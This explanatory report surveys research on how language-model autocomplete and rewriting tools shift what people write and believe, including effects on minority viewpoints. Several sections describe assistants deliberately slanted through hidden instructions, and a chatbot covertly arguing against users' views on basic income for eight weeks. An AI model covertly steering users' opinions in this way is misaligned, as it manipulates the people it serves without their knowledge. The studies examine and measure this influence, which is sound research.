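# How language model suggestions affect users' opinions and minority viewpoints

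## How language models take part in what people write online

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Since about 2023, several large online platforms have built language models into the boxes where people write posts, comments and petitions. The model may finish a sentence, redraft a paragraph or recommend softening a phrase. This text or advice is called a *suggestion*, and the writer can accept, edit or ignore it. Suggestions interest researchers because they appear while a person is putting an opinion into words, and because a single model can reach millions of writers. Much of the research is about whether suggestions change what people write and also what they think, and what happens to opinions that few people hold.

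### Kinds of suggestion

Suppose someone joins a thread about a proposed ban on semi-automatic rifles and types: "Background checks are fine by me, but a ban punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Typical city politicians." The writer supports background checks but opposes the ban, and adds an insult.

*Autocomplete* suggests how to continue a sentence while the person is still typing. After "Background checks are fine by me, but", it might show "they don't go far enough" in grey text. This continuation is fluent and common, but it contradicts what this writer was about to argue. Someone with a firm view will ignore the suggestion, while it gives an ending to someone who didn't have one in mind.

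*Rewriting* replaces a draft the person has already written. A button marked "improve" might return: "I support background checks and understand the concerns on both sides. A ban raises fair questions for responsible owners, and I hope we can find a solution that keeps everyone safe." This version removes the insult but also most of the objection, so a reader could not tell that its author opposes the ban.

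When a tool gives advice on tone, the writer still chooses the words. The tool might flag the last sentence of a comment as an attack on a group and suggest naming the decision at issue instead. A writer who follows that advice can remove the insult without changing the argument. But advice can also affect the substance. If the writer follows a suggestion to acknowledge the other side, the comment's argument changes as well as its tone.

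Some tools draft a whole text from a short description. For example, a model given "petition against the rifle ban" can produce several paragraphs, including reasons the petitioner had never considered.

The shift can be smaller than in the rifle example. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education and gets back a post that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". Both versions support the idea, so they have the same *stance*, but the second is much more enthusiastic. The researchers score opinions on a continuous scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) to capture such differences in strength, which a for-or-against label would not show.

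### How a model produces its words

A language model works by prediction. It takes in a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"), draws one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the operation. At each step it computes

P(next token | platform's instructions, thread, writer's draft, tokens so far)

where the bar means "given". The writer controls only one of the items to the right of the bar. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, built a rewriting tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 that shows what such a request can contain. Their software sent the model the Reddit thread, the participant's nationality and stance on the issue, the draft comment, and whichever options the participant had ticked, such as a polite tone or a middle ground between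 opposing views. Since the draw involves chance, a writer who asks again with the same draft can get a different suggestion.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model until it predicts a vast body of text well, much of it from the internet. Phrases and positions that are common in that text become likelier in the output. Developers then tune the model toward answers that human raters favour or that follow written guidelines, which can reward polite and balanced wording. Either stage can introduce a slant without anyone intending it. Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models from five families to improve or draft posts while preserving their meaning. They found *directional bias*, a consistent push toward one side of a question, such as toward gun control or against atheism. The families leaned in largely similar directions, and the researchers suggest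 this may be because their training data overlap.

A platform can also change the slant of a model's output without retraining the model, by changing the instructions it places before the user's text. To check their method, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a range of ideological viewpoints to these instructions. As the added viewpoint became more conservative, the models shifted text less in favour of abortion, and in some cases the shift reversed. Someone who clicks "improve" usually doesn't see the instructions or the version that different instructions would have produced.

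### From one suggestion to collective opinion

A suggestion has to go through several steps to affect what a community thinks. The platform shows it to a writer, who accepts, edits or ignores it and then publishes a text. Writing the text may change the writer's own views. Other people read it, respond and perhaps adjust their views, and some of them then write with the same model, which starts the sequence again.

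Influence can be lost at any of these points. Writers in the experiment by Shahid and colleagues accepted 62% of suggestions as offered, but they had to request at least one, so the figure does not show how often people would ask for help unprompted. Change.org, a petition site that added a drafting tool in 2023, provides evidence from ordinary use. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model generated more than half of the petitions from people who had access to the tool. That uptake is high, but the researchers could not observe who had used the tool, so they based their estimate on a classifier they trained to recognise its output.

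An *expressed opinion* is the position that a published text takes. An *attitude* is the position that a person reports holding, which researchers usually measure with a survey after the writing task. A suggestion can change the first without changing the second. The rifle commenter might accept the milder version out of haste, because they suspect moderators would delete the original, or because the milder version now seems right, and the published comment would be the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the writer afterwards and compare the answer with those of similar people who wrote without suggestions. A later follow-up would show whether any difference lasts. A person could also read a suggestion, reject it and still be slightly persuaded by it.

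A change in the text alone can still do harm, because readers see only the opinions people express. If many opponents of the ban publish softened comments, other opponents will see a thread where hardly anyone seems to object, and may decide to keep quiet. Collective opinion could shift this way even though the suggestions persuaded none of the people who first accepted them.

### Minority viewpoints and marginalised groups

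Discussions of this risk often conflate minority viewpoints with marginalised groups. A *minority viewpoint* is an opinion that few people in a given discussion hold, whoever they are. A *marginalised group* is a set of people with less social power, such as a religious, ethnic or sexual minority, whatever their opinions.

The two coincide when a Muslim writer defends Islam in a thread where nearly every other comment attacks it. They come apart in the case of opposition to same-sex marriage. Of the 52 Americans who wrote comments without help in the study by Shahid and colleagues, or with it, 15% opposed same-sex marriage and 75% supported it. An opponent in that group held a minority viewpoint, which does not by itself make someone a member of a marginalised group. Among the 51 Indian writers, 43% were opposed and 35% in favour, so there the same opinion was the most common one. (These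 are small samples of online crowd workers, and the figures should not stand in for the two countries.)

The same tool can affect minority groups and minority viewpoints differently. A model that tones down hostile remarks about gay people may make a thread easier for gay users to join, but also narrow the range of opinion about marriage that appears in it. Whether that is a gain depends partly on whether the aim was to protect gay users or the range of opinion, and on whether the model removed only the hostility or the opinion along with it.

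### Features that platforms have deployed

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, ran one of the best-known rewriting tools. A software developer described the site's AI-assisted post editor in an August 2023 blog post, *LinkedIn has an AI Assisted Editor for Post* (Guadagno 2023). Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the post-improvement feature was active for more than two years. LinkedIn announced its removal at the end of July 2026. On the same day, the company gave users a way to flag "slop", a common name for low-quality machine-made content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, 2026). Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, had flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones on the site as fully AI-generated. Those figures include text that people pasted in from outside tools, so they do not measure the effect of LinkedIn's own tool.

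LinkedIn's replacement, Post Proofreader, still suggests changes, but more transparently. It is available to paying Premium members and marks each proposed change in the draft, so writers can see it before applying it (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*). This should make a shift in meaning easier to catch, provided that writers read the marks. LinkedIn has also begun to rank comments lower when its classifiers suspect that a model wrote them. It reported that views of such comments fell by more than 20% during testing, according to Hutchinson's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (2026). Someone who accepts a polished suggestion from another tool may therefore lose readers.

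Change.org's petition writer uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description of a cause. After months of trials, it launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023 and reached Australia eleven weeks later. Corpus and colleagues used that delay to measure the tool's effects. Their September 2026 paper describes the tool as available to petitioners, though their data end in 2024.

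The closest thing to a comment assistant on a major platform in late 2026 is Meta's creator assistant, a chatbot for people who publish on Facebook and Instagram. Meta added automated replies to it in November (Hutchinson, *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot*, 2026). This report counts an automated reply as a suggestion only if a person approves it before it goes out. Shahid and colleagues' rewriting tool is closer to a comment assistant, but they built it for an experiment.

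Other features affect readers without changing the writer's text. In 2024, X (formerly Twitter) introduced an "Explain this post" button that lets readers ask the model Grok for background on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who audited the button for bias on abortion, describe it as still deployed in 2026. YouTube has used models to summarise videos, and Facebook has an AI search that can draw on public commentary. Hutchinson covered an update to that search in *Meta improves AI options on Facebook* (2026). These tools act at the last stage of the sequence, when a reader forms an impression of what others think, so they can affect how an opinion comes across even if its author wrote it without a model's help.

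### The worry about "constructive" comments

Several of these tools are meant to improve a text, which for comments on divisive questions often means making them more constructive. Researchers define a *constructive comment* as one that combines argument with politeness. Shahid and colleagues used that definition when they tested whether a model could help Indian and American participants reply to hostile threads about Muslims and gay people. They argued that if individuals and communities start to adjust their opinions to what a model rates as constructive, suggestions could lead to *algorithmic conformity*, which means going along with a machine's judgement against one's own. Over time, this could suppress minority viewpoints and curb freedom of speech.

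For example, a Muslim participant who was answering an Islamophobic thread accepted the model's "neutral" wording, suspecting that a Muslim's views might be "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". This is a single report, and the participant did not describe a change of mind about Islam, but did lose confidence that the original opinion was fit to publish. That loss of confidence is enough to alter the thread, and it affected a member of a group the thread was attacking.

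Writers may feel more pressure to meet a model's idea of a good comment outside an experiment, because platforms already moderate and rank comments partly by how constructive they are, and often tell users to be constructive. Even writers who disagree with the model's idea therefore have a reason to meet it. The study did not test whether people's opinions then change too. The researchers asked participants for their views on same-sex marriage and Islam before the writing task, but not again afterwards, when they asked about satisfaction, difficulty and the sense of owning the text. They presented the loss of minority viewpoints as a possibility and called for researchers to investigate systematically how autocomplete and rephrasing affect the diversity of what people write.

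The same researchers built the tool because many people find it tiring or upsetting to disagree online and stay out of the argument, so less common opinions disappear from the thread. Suggestions can counter this by helping a hesitant person post an unpopular view. But if a suggestion also makes the view milder and more familiar, the opinion that the person wanted to express is still missing from the thread.

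## Experiments on whether biased autocomplete changes attitudes

Shahid and colleagues left open whether suggestions change attitudes as well as comments. Other researchers have tested this by biasing an autocomplete assistant toward one side of a question, randomly assigning people to write with or without it, and then surveying everyone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a difference at the end most likely comes from the assistant.

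### The first large test

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers wanted a topic with some political relevance on which few people have entrenched views. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 received suggestions arguing that social media is good for society, and 491 received suggestions arguing the opposite.

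The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-3. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, grey text began to extend the sentence letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model still tended to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. Human raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of the sentences that participants began and the model finished.

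To measure expressed opinion, 500 judges labelled the sentences in the posts. Among people who wrote unaided, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Compared with them, users of the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and users of the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the percentage of such sentences may not have doubled.

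The researchers also scored each sentence from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). The posts in each assisted group differed from the unaided posts by about 0.29 on this scale (0.25 to 0.33). Dividing that by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary between people, gives an effect size that can be compared across scales:

d = difference between group averages / standard deviation = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

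If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant would score higher than a randomly chosen unaided writer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Haste accounted for some of this effect. The difference was 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower group had more time than it needed to write five sentences, and its posts still leaned toward the position in the assistant's suggestions. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model, so most were not simply pasting in its suggestions.

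The effect on attitudes was less than half as large as the effect on the text, so a slanted post is a poor guide to how far its writer's own view has moved. In the survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (d = 0.22, p < 0.001). By the same bell-curve conversion, a randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen unaided writer about 56% of the time. Users of the critical assistant moved the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19, p < 0.005).

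### What the comparison groups rule out

Writing about a subject can change a person's mind because it makes them think about it, so the unaided group provides a baseline for the effect of writing alone. The two assisted groups, whose assistants had opposite slants, diverged in their opinions of social media. If using any clever assistant made people warm to technology, both groups would have become more favourable to social media.

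Two gaps remained. First, the researchers deliberately did not measure attitudes before the task, since people who have just stated a position tend to stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed beforehand, but those recollections had also shifted, by 14% of a standard deviation, so they are an unreliable baseline. Second, the assisted groups had read arguments the control group never saw, and a leaflet with the same arguments might have changed attitudes as much.

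Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both gaps in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and shares four authors with the 2023 study.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects, which made it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose and give the answer they thought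 the researchers wanted.

On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those of the unaided group. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* explains that 1 stood for "no", 3 for "not sure" and 5 for "yes". Because half a point is an average, it could mean that everyone moved slightly towards the assistant's position, or that half the participants moved a full step and the rest did not move.

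The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the way people encountered the arguments must account for some of the shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to include slanted viewpoints in their own writing. That is plausible, but the list also differed from autocomplete in repetition and timing. People read the list once, before writing, whereas suggestions reappeared after each pause and continued the person's current sentence. The comparison does not separate these differences from the act of writing, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to isolate a psychological mechanism.

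In the second experiment, the researchers added the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their attitudes weeks before the writing task, long enough for most to forget their exact answers and feel less bound by them. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting gas and oil from rock). GPT-4 produced the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested text arguing that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

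People who used the assistant moved from their own earlier position toward the assistant's. The control group's attitudes did not shift, as they would have if the change had come from the news or from the tendency of extreme answers to move toward the middle when people are asked again. The topics included the death penalty, on which many Americans have held an opinion for years, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately avoided an issue with entrenched views.

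### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people who used the assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes were also closer to the assistant's position than the control group's were. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, being able to ignore suggestions protects writers less than it seems to.

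The evidence that the suggestions influenced participants who accepted none of them is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. If confident writers tend to turn down help, and also tend to have done well in tests and to approve of them, the people who accepted nothing would favour testing more than the average control participant even if the suggestions had no effect on them.

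Comparing people who accept no suggestions with the whole control group could also understate the shift, because those who accept nothing may include many who already disagreed with the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. Measuring opinions beforehand helps by showing where each person started, but people who refuse suggestions may still be easier or harder to persuade than others. To measure the effect of exposure alone, researchers could show everyone the suggestions and disable the accept key for a random half.

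People can also take up an idea from a suggestion without accepting its text. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had suggested text about it, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. A writer recorded as accepting no suggestions may therefore still have put the assistant's argument in their own words.

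### A comparison with a neutral assistant

In the experiments described so far, the control group had no assistant. A separate team, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), compared slanted suggestions with neutral ones in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*. They had 672 people read two equally strong CVs for a financial analyst job, from "Jennifer" and "John", and write an evaluation of each from memory. All participants used autocomplete, and the suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, some participants saw words stereotypically associated with men, such as "confident" and "competitive". Others saw words stereotypically associated with women, such as "friendly", and a control group saw neutral words. Since everyone had an assistant, only the slant could explain a difference between the groups.

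The slant clearly changed the evaluations but affected only some of the participants' judgements. Participants who saw the stereotypically male words rated Jennifer 0.39 points less warm and 0.30 points less friendly, relative to John, on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of her leadership, experience and assertiveness did not change reliably, and neither did their hiring decisions. In this group, 44% chose Jennifer, compared with 41% in the neutral group and 39% in the group that saw stereotypically female words.

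The salary results are harder to interpret. The neutral group offered Jennifer an average of $984 less than John, a statistically significant gap. With the stereotypically male words, the gap was $356 and no longer significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions eliminated it. But they tested each group's gap separately, and finding that only one is significant does not show that the two gaps differ.

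They also checked whether people who saw or accepted more suggestions shifted further, and found no consistent dose-response pattern in salaries or hiring. That doesn't rule out an effect, because participants again chose how much to accept. The study is also only loosely comparable to the others. Participants were judging a stranger they had just read about, and their own evaluations stayed on the screen while they gave the ratings, so they may have based the ratings on what they had written. Still, the results suggest that slanted suggestions can change what people write and some of their impressions without changing their decisions.

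### How many people notice

Most participants who used the assistant did not think it was biased. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. This split is approximate because the researchers grouped people using the recollections described above. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of assisted writers found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

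When a model leans toward the common view, people who hold a minority viewpoint are more likely than those who agree with the model to notice the slant and reject its suggestions. But most participants who disagreed with the model in the 2023 experiment did not notice the slant, even though the researchers had made it about as strong as they could.

Participants sometimes change their answers to please the experimenter, which psychologists call a demand effect. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This low awareness makes a demand effect less likely, because people would find it difficult to deliberately go along with an influence they had not noticed.

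### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before writing that the assistant was biased, and told others after they had finished. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes compared with participants who used the same assistant and heard nothing about its bias. Such messages should help if people are swayed because they do not see the bias, and the researchers had expected them to, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

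Studies of other kinds of AI persuasion have mostly found similar results, especially when a label only identifies the source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, regardless of whether they were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 97.8% of people who were told they were talking to an AI remembered the label, but it made almost no difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them. The data ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. However, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

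More detailed warnings do not always work either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read about how a flattering chatbot behaves saw it differently but were no less swayed by its advice. The researchers suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. That would fit the autocomplete experiments, where most participants denied being influenced.

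The best evidence that a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In this experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). These participants also wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer notice about biases that AI companies try to correct did not have the same effect.

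Users in this experiment were in a conversation, where they could see an opponent and answer it, whereas autocomplete puts the argument into the user's own sentence. That difference may explain why the warning showed no effect in the autocomplete experiment, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect one. If the warning had cut the half-point shift by 28%, the difference would have been 0.14 points, which an experiment with 1,097 people spread over several groups could easily miss. The result is good evidence that a warning does not remove most of the influence, but weaker evidence that it does nothing.

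Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion while the writer considers it. Another option is to describe the assistant's values. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that, in a study of 149 participants in India and the United States, people relied less on an assistant when they saw an overview of the values it was said to have. But relying less on the text does not guarantee a smaller change in attitude, since attitudes also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI for help.

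### From the experiments to ordinary use

The researchers deliberately made these assistants strongly biased to find out whether the effect was possible. The results therefore do not show how large the effect would be for an assistant that nobody deliberately biased. Tsirtsis and colleagues found slants in ordinary models too, but Jakesch and colleagues expect the opinions in most deployed tools to be less definite than those in their experiment. The results apply more directly to a company or government that writes a slant into its assistant's hidden instructions, as Jakesch and colleagues did with only two short ones.

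Participants used the assistant in a single session and answered the survey soon afterwards. Regular users see suggestions every day, so the influence could build up, or they could learn to ignore the suggestions. The shift may also fade. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was "likely transient", and neither team followed participants long enough to see whether it lasted.

The participants were recruited online and wrote because the researchers asked them to. In the 2023 experiment, they earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, which rewards speed, and the fastest writers were the most affected. Six in ten participants leaned liberal. People who join a real online discussion usually care about its subject and expect replies, which might make them harder to sway, but they might also be in just as much of a hurry.

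Naaman argues that even a small influence could decide an election, telling Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That many votes can decide a close race, but the experiments measured answers to survey questions about single issues. To change a result, the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day and affect how people vote, and enough voters would have to use assistants that lean the same way.

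## Why writing with suggestions may change a writer's view, and whether the change lasts

A biased autocomplete assistant shifted attitudes more than a list of the same arguments did, so something about writing with suggestions may add to their influence. To study what happens as people write with suggestions, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant first wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant biased towards one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session on a video call, including every suggestion that appeared, and paused at key moments to ask what the participant had been thinking or planning to write.

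### Reactive writing

Psychologists usually say that a writer starts by recalling something relevant, then puts it into words and then judges the result. The participants began this way. But when they paused to think, a suggestion appeared within about two seconds, and many dropped their own thought to read it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence."

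Participants then had to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion, which some found easier than writing their own sentence. Their standard for accepting text was often low. Some accepted it because they admired the phrasing, or because it did not contradict what they had planned to say. Two came to trust the assistant enough to accept suggestions with the tab key before reading them in full.

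After accepting a suggestion, participants often added examples from their own lives or edited it to sound more like themselves. These edits tended to keep the main idea. One person, unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest. Participants who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a counterargument, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

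Bhat and colleagues call this process *reactive writing*, in which writers develop their ideas by responding to outside text instead of starting from their own thoughts. But three participants found the assistant constantly intrusive, and one of them typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. With only 19 interviews, the researchers could describe how reactive writing happens, but not how common it is.

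### Topics suggested and topics written about

For a larger sample, Bhat and colleagues used 1,291 logs from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so the interviews are their only new data. The logs can help explain how the effect in that experiment came about, but they are not independent evidence that the effect exists.

The logs fit the participants' accounts of spending time on suggestions. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a 250-second session. Unaided writers also pause to think, and the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during those pauses. They attribute the other 40 seconds or so to evaluating the suggestions.

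The researchers then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction". That topic made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, 14.5% of the text in its users' essays, and 7.5% of the text those users typed themselves. Across all the topics and both assistants, how often the assistant suggested a topic accounted for 85% of the variation in how much people wrote about it. The figure was 51% after the researchers removed the suggested text that people had accepted.

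Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person's essay mentioned it by 3.97, or by 1.65 counting only text the person typed themselves. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of people would have mentioned a topic anyway, seeing a suggestion would raise that share to about 50%, or to about 29% counting only text they typed themselves.

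Part of this link probably exists because what people write affects the suggestions they get. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, while users of the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants must have caused most of that difference, but it includes suggested text that users accepted. There is weaker evidence that the suggestions also influenced what users typed themselves.

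### Why writers still feel in control

Participants could reject, edit or delete any suggestion, and many took this as proof that the writing was their own. One said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions. Another noticed a change ("I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance") but did not mind, because they could always take the text back.

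Writers do have this control, but only over the suggestions they see. They cannot weigh an argument that the assistant does not suggest and they do not think of themselves, and reading suggestions leaves them less time to think of their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A writer can agree with every sentence in a post that is still more one-sided than what they would have written alone.

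Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting in the news, where coverage affects which issues people consider important even if it does not change their positions. They recommend using autocomplete mainly when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance could go in a sidebar, where writers can choose to consult them. They did not test this design, but it would give writers more time to finish a thought before reading a suggestion.

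### Three explanations for the change in attitude

Steering what people write about does not necessarily change what they believe. Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 autocomplete experiments, gave three possible explanations for such a change in the interview with Dolan.

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts, or a belief and an action, conflict. Suppose an opponent of standardised tests accepts several suggestions and notices that the essay now praises testing. The writer could relieve the discomfort by becoming more favourable to tests. If dissonance causes the change, attitudes should shift most when the text contradicts the writer's earlier view. They should shift less when the writer had no choice about the text, because the lack of choice explains the contradiction.

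In *self-perception*, people who are unsure what they think infer an opinion from their own behaviour, as an observer would, without feeling any discomfort. A writer might think, "I wrote that tests are fair, so I suppose I believe it." According to *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework*, this should happen mainly when people have a weak sense of their own attitude and have chosen the behaviour freely. The shift should therefore be largest among undecided writers and small among those who regard the text as the machine's work.

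*Biased scanning* means that one side's arguments come to mind more easily. A writer who has just spent five minutes on the advantages of testing will think of those advantages first when answering a survey about it. Under this explanation, it should not matter much whether the writer chose freely or accepted the suggested text, as long as the writer has thought about the arguments. The shift should fade as other arguments come back to mind.

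Biased scanning is the simplest explanation for why attitudes also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. But dissonance or self-perception could still have affected anyone who put the assistant's arguments in their own words. Bhat and colleagues also raise the possibility that writers persuade themselves as they add their own reasons and examples to a suggestion. Earlier research found that arguments people produce or elaborate on influence them more than arguments from someone else.

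The best evidence about the role of choice comes from research without AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic type of dissonance experiment with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). Some students wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, and others wrote about a neutral subject (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). Those who argued for the increase became less opposed to it. But it made no significant difference whether the researchers stressed that the essay was voluntary or simply told students to write it.

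This result supports the idea that writing can change attitudes, and it fits biased scanning better than the two explanations that depend on free choice. It is not conclusive, because critics pointed out that even students who were simply told what to write felt moderately free. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues reply that participants given such instructions in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and researchers had still read those studies as support for dissonance. The critics also found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. But this could be because students with strong opinions feel less free when arguing against those opinions and are also harder to persuade.

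### An experiment to tell them apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers could measure people's attitudes a few weeks in advance and then have everyone write with autocomplete. Half would get slanted suggestions and half neutral ones. Within each half, one group would write as usual, and three others would each write with a different change to the procedure. The table shows how each change should affect the attitude shift, measured as the difference between the slanted and neutral halves.

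| Change to the procedure | Cognitive dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers have to include certain suggestions | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | Little change |
| Researchers say beforehand that the flickering grey text makes people tense | Smaller shift | Little change | Little change |
| Writers read arguments for the other side before the survey | Little change | Little change | Smaller shift |

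Each person in the group without a choice would have to include the sentences that someone with a similar earlier attitude had freely accepted, so the two would have similar texts but differ in how much choice they had. The message about tension gives people another explanation for any discomfort, so they have less need to relieve it by changing their minds. Because reading the opposing arguments might itself be persuasive, people with neutral suggestions would read them too.

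The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the usual shift is 0.2 standard deviations, roughly what Jakesch and colleagues found, and one of the changes removes it completely. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 4 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 784

or about 6,300 people across the eight groups. The 4 reflects the four group averages in each comparison, and 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that power and significance level. Measuring attitudes in advance would reduce the number somewhat. The researchers should also ask how free people felt, given the dispute over the tuition experiment.

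The best way to protect writers may depend on which explanation is right. If biased scanning is the main cause, showing arguments from several sides should help more than a warning, since knowing that a suggestion is slanted does not bring the missing arguments to mind. That could be why warnings failed in the autocomplete experiment. If self-perception matters more, clearly marking the model's words might make writers less likely to treat them as evidence of their own beliefs.

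### How long a shift lasts

Neither autocomplete experiment included a follow-up, so the evidence on whether the change lasts comes from chatbot research. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version with hidden instructions. For the next eight weeks, when a conversation offered a natural opening, this version argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

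Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert arguments and 21 after the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on that support. The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation and did not check how much of it remained later.

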